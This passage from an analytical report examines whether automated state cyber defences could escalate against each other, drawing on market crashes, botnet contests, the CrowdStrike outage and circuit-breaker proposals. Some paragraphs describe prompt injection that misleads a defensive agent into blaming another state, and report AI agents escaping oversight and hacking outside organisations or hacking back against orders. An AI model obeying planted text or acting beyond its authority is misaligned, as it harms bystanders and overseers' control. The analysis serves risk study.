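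| ECHOTRIBBLE | Find and disable targets | Planned, one bid chosen |
| British autonomous defence | Defend military networks | Research |

No system in the table is publicly known to attack another state's computers without a person's approval. But the public record may be incomplete. MonsterMind became known only because Snowden talked about it.

### Why cyber operations have seldom escalated

Cyber operations between states have seldom escalated, even when they did great damage. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya caused billions of dollars of damage around the world and hit Russian companies too, yet no government treated it as a reason for war. Governments therefore seem unlikely to retaliate with force for a lesser intrusion, such as the theft of a file.

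Governments could write this caution into their rules for automated responses. But their record is weak evidence of how much two automated defences would amplify each other's responses. The scenario requires systems with advance authority to respond, and without that authority the loop could not form.

Preparation time is another obstacle to rapid automated retaliation. An attacker usually needs months to find a way into a particular network and keep it open without the owner noticing. A defence that detects an intrusion will not be able to enter the intruder's systems immediately unless somebody has already prepared a route. States do prepare such routes, but for targets they have chosen in advance, which may not include the computers behind a new attack.

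The computers that an automated defence can most easily reach often don't belong to the attacker. Hackers working for Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, took over more than 200,000 home routers, cameras and other consumer devices so that their activity would look like ordinary internet traffic, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. A defence that traced an attack to one of these devices and disabled it would have cut off a bystander's router or camera and left the hackers with nearly all of their network.

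Tools for breaking into systems are also scarce, and a software update can make one useless overnight. Using one may also show the victim which flaw to fix. Just Security cites Jon Bateman's finding that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the attackers used up what they had prepared.

A limited supply of tools would end even a fast-growing exchange. In the version where each step multiplies activity by 1.5, if each side had 50 tools and every action used one up, both sides would run out during the fifth round trip, after 100 actions. The stop orders in the flash crash were limited in the same way. But a real tool can sometimes be used more than once, because it can work on many machines until the victims find and fix the flaw it exploits.

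These last objections apply to break-ins. But flooding a server with traffic requires neither access to it nor a secret flaw, and a botnet can do it repeatedly. A defence that responded to a flood with one of its own would face far fewer practical obstacles, though it would do less lasting damage.

### The FBI and Flax Typhoon, 2024

Operators used this kind of attack against the US government in 2024. The botnet of 200,000 devices belonged to Flax Typhoon, a group of hackers who the United States says work for the Chinese state. With a court's permission, the FBI took control of the botnet's servers and used them to send commands that disabled the malware on the infected devices.

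The operators fought back by trying to move the botnet to new servers and flooding the FBI's systems with traffic, FBI director Christopher Wray said at an event covered by The Record. The FBI coped with the traffic and found the new servers "in just a matter of hours". The operators then destroyed their own servers and abandoned the botnet.

An account by Rundle (2025), reposted on the blog *is fbi your cyber bestie*, adds details from an FBI official named Leatherman. The struggle lasted a weekend, and the operators won back some of the devices. They seemed not to know that their opponent was the US government, and they gave up when they found out. Leatherman said they found out after the FBI put its own notice on the site it had seized, but Wray thought they realised when the FBI went after the new servers.

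Everything known about this exchange comes from American officials, and China denied any involvement in the botnet, according to DW's *FBI disrupts major Chinese hacking group, director says* (2024). But the outline is clear enough to compare with the scenario. Each side detected what the other did and acted on machines it did not own, using means it had ready. The exchange ended after about two rounds.

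In Velez-Green's scenario, each side must trace an attack to its source. The operators responded without knowing whom they were fighting, and stopped once they found out. An automated defence that reacts to an address, regardless of who is behind it, would not stop for that reason. The choice was also easier for the operators than it would be for a government, because they worked for a company and could give up one botnet and build another, whereas a state cannot abandon its military networks.

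The FBI did not retaliate for the flood either. It absorbed the traffic and continued the operation, so its actions depended on where the botnet was and very little on how fiercely the operators resisted. This kept the gain low but did not end the rivalry. Wray called the operation "one round in a much longer fight", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Earlier that year the US government had cleaned up another botnet linked to Chinese state hackers. ASIS International's *FBI* reports that this court-authorised operation deleted the KV Botnet malware from routers, most of which were too old to receive security updates, and cut their links to the machines controlling them. Like Welchia, such cleanups alter private property, but in the Flax Typhoon case the FBI had tested its commands extensively beforehand and sent them through the botnet's own servers, so it did not need to clog networks by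 searching the internet for machines.

### Which obstacles AI agents would weaken

Just Security's article defines "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" as systems that could carry out operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. According to the article, such agents are technically feasible before the end of the decade on current trends.

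Such agents would help most directly with preparation. Skilled people are the main limit on how many networks a state can break into and how long it can stay in them. If agents did that work, a state could keep routes open into many more networks, and losing one would matter less. Agents that find new flaws would also replenish the supply of tools. In the calculation above, a defence could then answer a higher share of detections, and the stock would last longer.

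The evidence on what agents can do changes quickly. Models scored close to zero on one security company's expert-level attack challenges until mid-2025, and 60 percent by late autumn. Dotterrer and colleagues still list serious weaknesses in a 2026 paper. Agents often stopped after one objective, or pursued a minor misconfiguration when a critical flaw was nearby. GPT-5.2 Codex completed none of the tasks in a test of realistic, multi-stage operations. That model is no longer current, so its score is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

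Dotterrer and colleagues think automated defence is further behind than automated attack. Most defensive agents learn in simulations where they can see the whole network, while a real defender gets partial, noisy and late information. Many agents also have to be retrained for a network of a different size. Poor detection lowers the gain, because more of the opponent's actions go unanswered. It can also produce false alarms that lead the defence to start an exchange itself.

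Attribution could also become less reliable. A language model processes instructions and data as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart. An intruder who wanted two states to fight could therefore leave text in a file that leads one state's defensive agent to blame the other. Developers have reduced the success rate of such attacks to about 1 percent in some internal tests. The intruder would need only one success, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would give a 63 percent chance of at least one.

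Agents may also act outside their own network without permission. Lawrence mentions incidents in which agents from leading AI companies escaped human oversight and hacked other organisations. A government's defensive agent could hack back even if the government had forbidden it. The other side would see an attack from a government network and might not believe that it was unauthorised.

Deliberate restraint might survive, since according to Just Security's article, such agents are unlikely to change governments' reasons for avoiding a serious conflict. The article's greater concern is an operation that spreads too far, or that the victim mistakes for an attack on its nuclear command systems. Neither would require a loop between automated defences. A single misread intrusion during a crisis could cause escalation, even if both states' automated defences were perfectly restrained.

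Agents strain human control more than any other part of states' record of restraint. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that an agent loses its speed advantage if people have to verify every action, but its errors build up unnoticed if they verify too few. Nobody has yet worked out how often people should check. Meanwhile, each side's progress gives the other a reason to deploy its own agents before they are ready. This is also a feedback loop, but it runs slowly, through budgets and procurement, so governments have years to interrupt it.

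The US Army intends to reduce its supervision. Eubank told the October conference that the command bases its limits on what human operators have learned and is working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

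## Automatic halts in markets and proposals for them between states

US stock exchanges have had circuit breakers, rules that stop trading automatically after a large enough fall, since 1988. Regulators redesigned them after the 2010 flash crash, and later crises tested them. Several writers now want something similar for conflicts between states.

### What US markets changed after 2010

The market-wide circuit breakers did not stop trading during the crash of 6 May 2010, which came at about 2:45 p.m. They were set to halt all share trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 10, 20 or 30 percent, but a 10 percent fall after 2:30 p.m. did not trigger a halt, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.* (2012).

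In May 2012 the SEC approved lower thresholds for halting trading. Before 3:25 p.m., trading in all US shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent below. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. These thresholds would probably have stopped trading in 2010, when the Dow was at one point down more than 9 percent.

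A 7 percent limit would have halted trading 13 times since 1962, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012). The old rules had halted it only once, in October 1997, when the limit was fixed at 350 points. That was a fall of 4.54 percent, and the SEC found little evidence that the market needed a halt.

Exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares after the SEC approved a trial on 10 June 2010 (the date is from White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility*). Mistaken trades set off several of these pauses, so the SEC replaced them with price bands, which prevent such trades.

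*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains how price bands can halt trading in a share. Each share has a reference price, roughly its average over the last five minutes, and nobody may trade it more than a set percentage above or below that price. For large companies the limit is 5 percent during most of the day and 10 percent just after the opening and before the close. If the reference price is $100, the share cannot trade below $95 at midday. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share stops everywhere for at least five minutes. A share that falls slowly can lose far more than 5 percent without a pause, because its reference price falls too.

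In November 2010 the SEC also banned stub quotes, placeholder prices far from the market price that led to some of the strangest trades in the crash, as SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020) recounts. That month it adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers' systems to block orders that look mistaken or exceed preset financial limits before they reach an exchange. Exchanges could already cancel trades at plainly wrong prices, and the SEC promised to make cancellations faster and more consistent, according to FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options*.

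### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, sent millions of unwanted orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades in 2005, so the old function could no longer detect when an order was finished.

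In 45 minutes the program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

The market access rule was already in force, and Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where these positions first appeared. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. But nothing connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. Knight relied on staff to watch a screen that did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. An internal system had sent 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, but this made those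 servers start using the old function too.

The failure at Knight involved only its own program, which would have kept sending orders whatever other traders did. It would probably not have triggered a market-wide halt, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others, which moves an index very little. The remedy was a limit on the program itself, applied at the last point before its orders left the company. An automated cyber defence could have a similar limit at the edge of its own network.

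### The halts of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US share prices opened sharply lower after a sell-off in Asia. Price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of more than three each. Four fifths of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

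Arbitrageurs normally keep the price of an exchange-traded fund close to the value of the shares it holds, but that morning they often could not trade the shares. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which opens stocks partly by hand on volatile days, had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks by 9:35, and pauses interrupted trading in others.

*Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NYSE, draws on interviews with market makers. Many said they would have liked to buy more but held back because they feared a market-wide halt, could not predict which trades the exchanges would cancel, and were constrained by the automatic risk limits required by the market access rule. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the number and speed of the pauses made it harder for prices to recover.

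The safeguards may therefore have formed a feedback loop, in which pauses discouraged buyers, prices moved further and more pauses followed. The strength of this loop is uncertain. One large fund, QQQ, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, although all the shares it held had opened on time. Wilson and colleagues argue from this that the NYSE's late opening was at most a secondary cause, a conclusion which favors the NYSE. Gerig and Murphy found that pauses were most common in funds that closely followed the S&P 500, and more common where trading had surged or waiting orders had disappeared. Heavy selling into a thin market could have caused many of the first pauses even if the rules had not made the price moves worse.

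The market-wide halt was never triggered because the index it relied on was out of date. An SEC research note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell as much as 7.8 percent below Friday's close. The official index fell only 5.2 percent because it still used Friday's prices for shares that had not yet started trading on the NYSE.

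Restarting trading also went badly. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines* argues that the price bands halted trading uniformly across exchanges, but that each exchange then reopened under its own rules, which may have added to the volatility.

### March 2020 and after

The market-wide halt was first used in its new form in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. It stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent. On 16 March, the index had fallen that far within about a second of the opening. The exchanges and several trading firms reviewed these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) and found that all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time.

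Other markets were slower to stop trading. The futures exchange in Chicago did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff waited for the news on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived after the halts.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, but on the first three days with a halt the index closed 7.6, 9.5 and 12 percent down, below the level that had triggered the halt. Investors had a good reason to sell because of the pandemic, and a pause could not remove it. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening, but encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares. It is hard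 to know what would have happened without the halts, because there were only four, all in the same fortnight.

The exchanges have since made the rules permanent, and they must now analyse any future halt in a report to the SEC.

A sudden change in a market index can also be misleading. On 5 August 2024 the VIX, which estimates future volatility from the prices of options, rose by an unprecedented amount before the market opened, when there was little trading in those options. A shortage of quotes, rather than a panic, could have triggered a halt tied to the VIX.

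### What a market halt needs

A halt works only if all the activity passes through venues that somebody can close, everyone accepts the same numerical measure of trouble, and one authority can stop everybody at once. It also helps if losses are reversible, so that a late halt can still undo some of the damage.

US markets have not always met these conditions. In 2010 the five-second pause covered only the futures market, in 2015 the index was out of date, and in 2020 one exchange stopped trading a minute after the rest.

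Two states in a cyber conflict would not reliably meet any of the conditions that let automatic halts work in markets. Their attacks can travel over networks that neither controls, each side knows only about the attacks it has detected, and no outside body can switch off both sides' defences. Stolen information also cannot be taken back once a rival has read it, whereas an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

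### Proposals for a circuit breaker in conflict

Velez-Green's 2015 essay for Defense One proposes a "human circuit breaker", a person who can shut down an automated operation before it gets out of control. Market circuit breakers are automatic because people are too slow, so a human one works only if the program has to wait for the person. Velez-Green also accepts that people in this role make mistakes, citing the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner.

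In an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that commanders with only minutes to decide will tend to accept the machine's recommendation, and that a person who can stop only one side may merely delay escalation. They want treaties to require an automatic breaker in every military AI system. It would use an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If the metric rose too fast, all sides' systems would pause or scale back their attacks but continue surveillance so that commanders could see what was happening.

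The paper acknowledges that the main difficulty is the lack of a central controller in combat. In a market, the exchange activates the circuit breaker, not the individual traders. The paper proposes a treaty requiring each side to build the breaker into its own systems, and cites the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. But compliance would be harder to verify than at a chemical plant, which stays in place between inspections, because a government could change its software minutes after an inspection. Two states could also calculate different values for the metric, especially in cyberspace, where each sees only part of what the other does, so one side's breaker could trip while the other's did not.

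They also consider an aggressor that stays just below the threshold by advancing slowly, much as a share price can slide without leaving its band. It could also trip the breaker on purpose after reaching its goal, so that the pause protected its gains. Brown, Gould and Hamilton reply that the metric could cover subtler forms of aggression and that defenders could still respond in proportion. They think some short-term defeats are worth accepting to prevent a wider war.

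Allowing proportionate responses could bring the problem back, because the gain would be above 1 if each side thought it proportionate to hit back slightly harder than it was hit.

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, propose thresholds that apply to one defender's system. They would allow it to act alone only within limits set in advance. It must ask a person or switch to a restricted mode if any of these conditions holds:

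*t* > *T*, or confidence < *τ*_C, or risk > *τ*_R, or externality > *τ*_X

Here *t* is presumably how long the system has been acting on its own, and *T* is the time allowed. Confidence is the system's level of certainty about the threat, risk is the harm its response might do, and externality is the effect on outsiders. The *τ* values are the limits for each.

The externality condition is the most useful for preventing escalation between states, because hacking back always affects someone else's machines. The confidence condition is weaker, because a fooled detector can report a wrong result with high confidence. The paper leaves the values to operators and regulators. It is also inconsistent about deception, listing it both as an action a system may take automatically and as one that requires a person.

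### When halting alone makes sense

A small game with invented payoffs shows when the side that stops hacking back first is worse off, the outcome Velez-Green warned about. In this game, states A and B are attacking each other automatically, and each can halt or continue its counterattacks.

Suppose an attack costs its victim 10. Counterattacking costs 2, in tools and in the risk of a wider conflict, but disables some of the attacking machines and so reduces the damage by 60 percent. Attacking a rival that has halted brings a benefit of 3, or 1 after costs. Each cell gives A's payoff first:

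| No blocking | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
| A continues | 1, −10 | −6, −6 |

This is Velez-Green's prisoner's dilemma: both sides continue and end up at −6, although both could have had 0.

Now suppose that each side can block 80 percent of the other's attack at the edge of its own network. An attack then costs its victim 2 and brings a benefit of only 0.6:

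| Both block 80 percent | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 0, 0 | −2, −1.4 |
| A continues | −1.4, −2 | −2.8, −2.8 |

Halting is now better whatever the other side does. A counterattack still removes 60 percent of the damage, but that prevents a loss of only 1.2, while counterattacking itself causes a loss of 2. With these numbers, a side under attack does better by halting than by continuing, even if the other side doesn't halt, once it can block more than two thirds of the attack. The FBI was in a similar position in 2024, when it could absorb the Flax Typhoon operators' flood of traffic without counterattacking.

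If only A can block, the outcome is less stable. A still does better by halting while B is attacking, but if B halts too, A can gain 1 by attacking B, which cannot block. The exchange could then stop and start repeatedly.

The right remedy also depends on how much a side benefits from attacking a rival that has stopped. If the benefit in the first table were 1 instead of 3, continuing alone would yield −1, and each side would halt if it were sure the other would. A simultaneous halt could then work. So could an agreement over a hotline between governments, though a hotline relies on people and is slower. With the original benefit of 3, either side would gain by breaking such an agreement.

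A truce could still hold if both sides expected many more rounds. A side that breaks it gains 1 once but loses 6 in every later round if the other side notices and goes back to attacking for good. Under the condition that Keppo and colleagues applied to prices, a side that is sure to be caught will keep the truce if it values the next round at least 14 percent as much as the current one. If its rival would notice only one violation in ten, the threshold rises to about 63 percent.

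### Limits that need no partner

A government can also limit its own automated defences without waiting for an agreement. As with the booksellers, the escalation depends on both sides' rules, so one side can sometimes stop it by changing its own.

In the earlier example, each side detected half of the other's actions and answered each of those with three, so a round trip multiplied activity by 2.25. If A answers with only one action, the factor falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the exchange dies out, even though B has changed nothing. Other limits on A's defence work differently:

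| Limit on A alone | Effect in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 counterattacks an hour | B answers with about 15 an hour, and the exchange stops growing | It may never end |
| Authority expires after 10 minutes | The exchange stops after about five round trips if each response takes a minute | Activity may already be 58 times as high |
| At most 50 target machines | The attack cannot spread to new networks without end | They may be the wrong machines |
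| A person approves each out-of-network response | A cannot hit back automatically | People may approve too readily |

A time limit on a system's authority is the weakest protection against a fast exchange. If each response took a second, a ten-minute limit would allow 300 round trips. The limit also has to take effect without a restart, whereas the Welchia worm's expiry date needed one. Yazdinejad and colleagues would let a person renew the system's authority when it expires, which is safe only if that person first checks what has happened since it was granted.

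A cap on the number of targets would stop the automatic red lines in Velez-Green's scenario from spreading retaliation indefinitely. It would do less to protect bystanders, since even one machine targeted by mistake could belong to a hospital.

Requiring human approval is the most dependable way to slow the loop, because the whole loop slows even if only one side requires it. Approval does not necessarily reduce the gain, though. A person who approves three counterattacks for every detection produces the same growth as a program that launches three, but over days instead of minutes.

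A rival that knows about these limits might attack more freely, expecting a weak or late response. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping the right to order a larger response themselves, since the limits apply only to what the program may do alone.

The limits should also leave blocking switched on, because a side that halts alone is safe only if it can still protect itself. But blocking may need its own limit. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that isolating part of one country's power grid could disrupt a neighbour's, and the neighbour might mistake this for an attack.

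## Which features of the cases carry over to state cyber defence

An accident between other people's programs is a warning to governments only about the features their own systems share. The table compares the five main cases on nine such features.

| Feature | Welchia | Botnet contest | Book price | Flash crash | AWS outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop or one-way reaction | One-way | Loop through the authors | Loop | Several loops | One-way deletion, then a loop in the lease queue |
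| Time per cycle | No cycle | Days to weeks | A day | Milliseconds to a minute | Not published |
| Gain | None | Not measured | About 1.27 | Volume loop probably below 1, stop orders unknown | Not published |
| Shared or identical systems | Same Windows flaw | Same default passwords, copied code | Same marketplace only | One futures exchange | Identical copies |
| Could each side see the other's rules? | Welchia's author could study Blaster | Yes, once Mirai's code was public | Only the prices | Only orders and trades | Same rules, one owner |
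| Intent to harm | Unclear | Yes | No | None, apart from one trader's fake orders | No |
| Harm to third parties | The Navy and others | Device owners, websites | None known | Small investors | Thousands of organisations |
| Who could stop it | Each network's owner, on its own machines | Authors, internet providers, police | Either seller | The exchange or the fund company | Amazon |
| Reversible losses | Mostly, within days | Mostly, except destroyed devices | Yes | Partly | Service yes, lost time no |

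No case in the table has every feature of Velez-Green's scenario. The book price is the only case with a measured gain above 1, but it was slow and harmed nobody. The stop orders formed the fastest loop, but they ran on an exchange that could halt all trading in the contract. The botnet authors were openly hostile to each other, but every cycle of their contest had to wait for a programmer. Anyone seeking a precedent for a fast, hostile and growing exchange has to combine features of different accidents and check each feature separately.

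### Rules that do harm only in combination

The growth of the book price depended on the product of both sellers' rules, and this carries over fully to an exchange between two automated defences. A government can't run its own defence against its rival's, so it would not know the product until the two met.

Bad design arguably explains most of the cases better than interaction does. Waddell & Reed's program would have sold at any price, and Amazon's address program contained a coding flaw. The book price is the only case in which each rule worked as its owner presumably intended and the harm came entirely from the combination. This is a good reason to expect accidents caused by interaction alone to be rarer than ordinary faults, but it is less reassuring about any particular pair of cyber defences, because they could have ordinary faults too.

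### Speed or lack of supervision

In several of these accidents, an attentive person with the authority to intervene would have had time to do so, although writers who cite them usually blame speed. The booksellers had weeks, Knight Capital had 45 minutes and Waddell & Reed had 13, though somebody at Waddell & Reed would have had to realise that the program was doing harm. Two steps were too fast for anyone to stop: the last milliseconds of the stop orders and the deletion of DynamoDB's address.

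Lack of supervision therefore caused more of the damage than speed did. This applies only partly to state cyber defence, because armed forces already assign people to check their defensive agents. But those people also have to understand what they see, and AWS staff spent the first 38 minutes of the outage working on the wrong fault.

Caton's argument about programs too fast for people to follow supports the opposite conclusion. The argument would hold for two defences that responded to each other within a fraction of a second, since no supervisor could keep up with them.

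### Constant reactions with the means at hand

The booksellers' programs responded to every price change, and a trading program can nearly always place another order. Neither feature carries over to state cyber defence as it is now publicly known, mainly because retaliation takes preparation. Hoffman's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021) cites an argument by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan that a state "cannot simply conjure up cyber options for immediate retaliation".

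Hoffman also gives a good reason why this might change. Defences based on machine learning can have hidden flaws that patches cannot permanently remove. To find one, an attacker may have to enter the defender's network long before a conflict, perhaps while the system is still in development. The defender also has a reason to enter the attacker's network, to learn which attack to prepare for. Each state would then have more ready-to-use routes into the other's systems.

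A state that finds an intruder in its networks often cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack, and may respond with intrusions of its own. People still choose each step in this feedback loop, but if defence were automated, the intrusions already in place would provide the means for a much faster one. Hoffman presents this as a possible worst case, and assumes that automated defences based on machine learning will work on a large scale.

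### Hidden rules and hostile intent

The visibility of the rules in the book case does not carry over to state cyber defence. Eisen worked out both booksellers' pricing rules from a public web page, but states keep the rules of their defences secret, so neither side could easily recognise a loop or predict where it would lead.

Secrecy does have an advantage, because a rival that knew exactly what triggers a defence could trigger it on purpose. According to Hoffman, the antivirus company Kaspersky was accused in 2015 of uploading fake malware samples to a shared database so that competitors' programs would flag harmless files.

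State cyber defence also differs in that it involves an enemy. Nobody was trying to make the booksellers' programs go wrong, whereas a hostile state can keep trying until something works. An enemy could produce at will an interaction that would otherwise be a rare coincidence. But the risk of war gives hostile governments a strong reason to hold back, which no bookseller had.

### Identical software

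Five weeks after Welchia appeared, seven security specialists warned in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) about Microsoft's dominance. They argued that one dominant operating system is "inherently dangerous" because a single flaw exposes nearly everyone, and that Microsoft made the danger worse by tying its applications closely to Windows.

Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @stake after the report came out. Three years later he considered the risk unchanged, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). By then Microsoft had announced that its next system, Windows Vista, would scramble its code to resist viruses and worms. This makes copies of a program differ, so an attack that works on one may fail on another.

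Later evidence came from CrowdStrike, a security company whose software runs inside the core of Windows and watches for signs of attack. Customers could delay new versions of the software, which the company released in stages, but not the frequent updates that specified which suspicious behaviour to look for.

On 19 July 2024 one of these updates crashed the computers that received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update expected 21 pieces of information about certain events, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program had never tried to read it. The new update required a particular value, so the program tried to read it from beyond the end of its data, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had missed the error because it was also built to expect 21.

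CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, or about 109,000 a minute, whereas Blaster had taken up to a week to infect 100,000. Airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights, and the failure also disrupted hospitals, banks and emergency call systems, according to Raghavan and Schneier's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (2024). By 29 July about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

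This was a single fault repeated on millions of machines, with no interaction between programs. Computers running Mac or Linux systems were unaffected, which supports Geer and colleagues. But the fault affected less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The damage was widespread because many critical services used the same security product, and a product can be that important without dominating the market.

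Using a variety of software also has drawbacks. The Wilson Center's *Responding to the CrowdStrike Outage* lists higher spending, new security problems and systems that work badly together, though it still describes Microsoft's ubiquity as a danger. An article in ProMarket cites the computer scientists Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, who point out that diversity increases the number of different attacks that can succeed somewhere in a system.

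Both sides of this argument can be right. Suppose a network has 10,000 machines, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of knowing a flaw in any given operating system:

| | One system | Ten systems, 1,000 machines each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker gets in somewhere | 10% | 65% |
| Chance that all machines are open to attack | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Machines open to attack, on average | 1,000 | 1,000 |

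If the flaws are independent, variety makes a break-in much more likely and a total collapse almost impossible. A military network that must keep working in a war would benefit. But a defence that automatically struck back at every break-in would do so more often, so variety would not necessarily make escalation less likely.

The danger of identical software carries over to each state's own network. It is less clear that identical software makes a loop between two states more likely, because rivals have good reasons not to buy their defences from the same company. Uniformity could still strengthen such a loop, because a stock of attack tools lasts longer if each tool works on thousands of identical machines.

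### Harm to bystanders and missing limits

Harm to bystanders carries over most clearly. It occurred in every case except the book price, and attackers who route their traffic through other people's devices make it likely in state operations too. Even a defence confined to a government's own network can harm outsiders. CrowdStrike's program ran only on computers whose operators had chosen it, but its failure still stranded airline passengers.

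The lack of limits also carries over to state cyber defence. The booksellers' programs had no maximum price, Waddell & Reed's had no minimum price, and CrowdStrike did not test its update on a small group of customers first. If it had first sent the update to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since introduced staged releases for these updates and given customers some control over when they receive them.

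However, limits can reduce protection. According to an article from USENIX, a computing association, fast updates are a key part of what CrowdStrike sells. A worm that doubled every nine minutes, as Blaster did at first, would grow about a hundredfold during an hour's delay. This is a serious objection to delaying an update that blocks attacks, but a much weaker objection to delaying an attack on somebody else's computers, which usually does less to protect the defender.

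### Stopping and undoing the damage

In most of the accidents, someone controlled enough of the system to stop the interaction. This carries over only partly to states, because each government controls only its own responses, though limiting those can sometimes be enough to stop an escalation.

The quick reversal seen in the flash crash does not carry over to cyber conflict between states. According to Caton, most of the trades at absurd prices were cancelled after the market closed. Share prices had already recovered much of their loss by then, partly because low prices attract buyers. Nothing pushes a conflict back towards its starting point as dependably. An exchange of cyberattacks may end when the states run out of tools, but the damage will still need to be repaired.

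Hoffman mentions researchers who think cyber operations can release tension by giving states an alternative to force. Much cyber damage is also arguably easier to repair than bomb damage. Most of CrowdStrike's customers had their machines working again within ten days. But ten days is a long time in a crisis, and a government may decide how to respond before it knows whether the damage is permanent.

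### Perrow's accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that covers several of these features after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His *Accidents, Normal* sorts systems by two properties, tight coupling and complex interaction. In complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand.

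A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failures are easy to understand even when nobody can stop them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Their instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and they made matters worse by following their training. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because, though rare, they are bound to happen eventually in complex, tightly coupled systems.

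Tight coupling and complexity require opposite forms of control. A tightly coupled system needs centralised control because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole. When a system is complex, only people close to a fault can work out what is happening, so control should be decentralised. Perrow doubts that an organisation can do both at once.

Caton applied this dilemma to automated cyber operations, drawing on a 1996 article about military command by Thomas Czerwinski. Suppose a faulty scanner at one base looks like an attack, and the defences at fifty other bases start to respond. Headquarters could stop all of them but would not know that the scanner was faulty, while the technician at the first base might know but could not stop the other bases. Caton therefore considered a centralised command system for such operations high-risk.

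In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts poorly and offers little help with policy. Perrow partly accepts the first objection, and attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to avoidable mistakes. The second objection matters for Caton's use of the theory because, without a way to measure complexity and coupling, calling cyber defence high-risk remains a judgement.

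Other researchers thought that good organisations could manage dangerous systems. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, whose crews changed almost completely about every forty months. On the carrier Enterprise, sailors had made about a million adjustments to the gear that stops landing aircraft, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Up to a dozen people might check each setting over shared radio channels.

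Carrier crews also had a practical answer to the problem of control. Senior officers ran the ship, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had to halt flights if he or she saw a danger, and would not be punished for being wrong. A cyber command could copy this by letting any operator suspend attacks on outside machines but only senior officers start them. The training behind the carriers' record would be harder to copy, because crews learned by repeating the real task at sea and no state can rehearse with its enemy's defences.

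Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both schools in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, arguing that the supposedly reliable organisations were never tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights. The good safety record of such systems therefore supports Perrow more than it refutes him.

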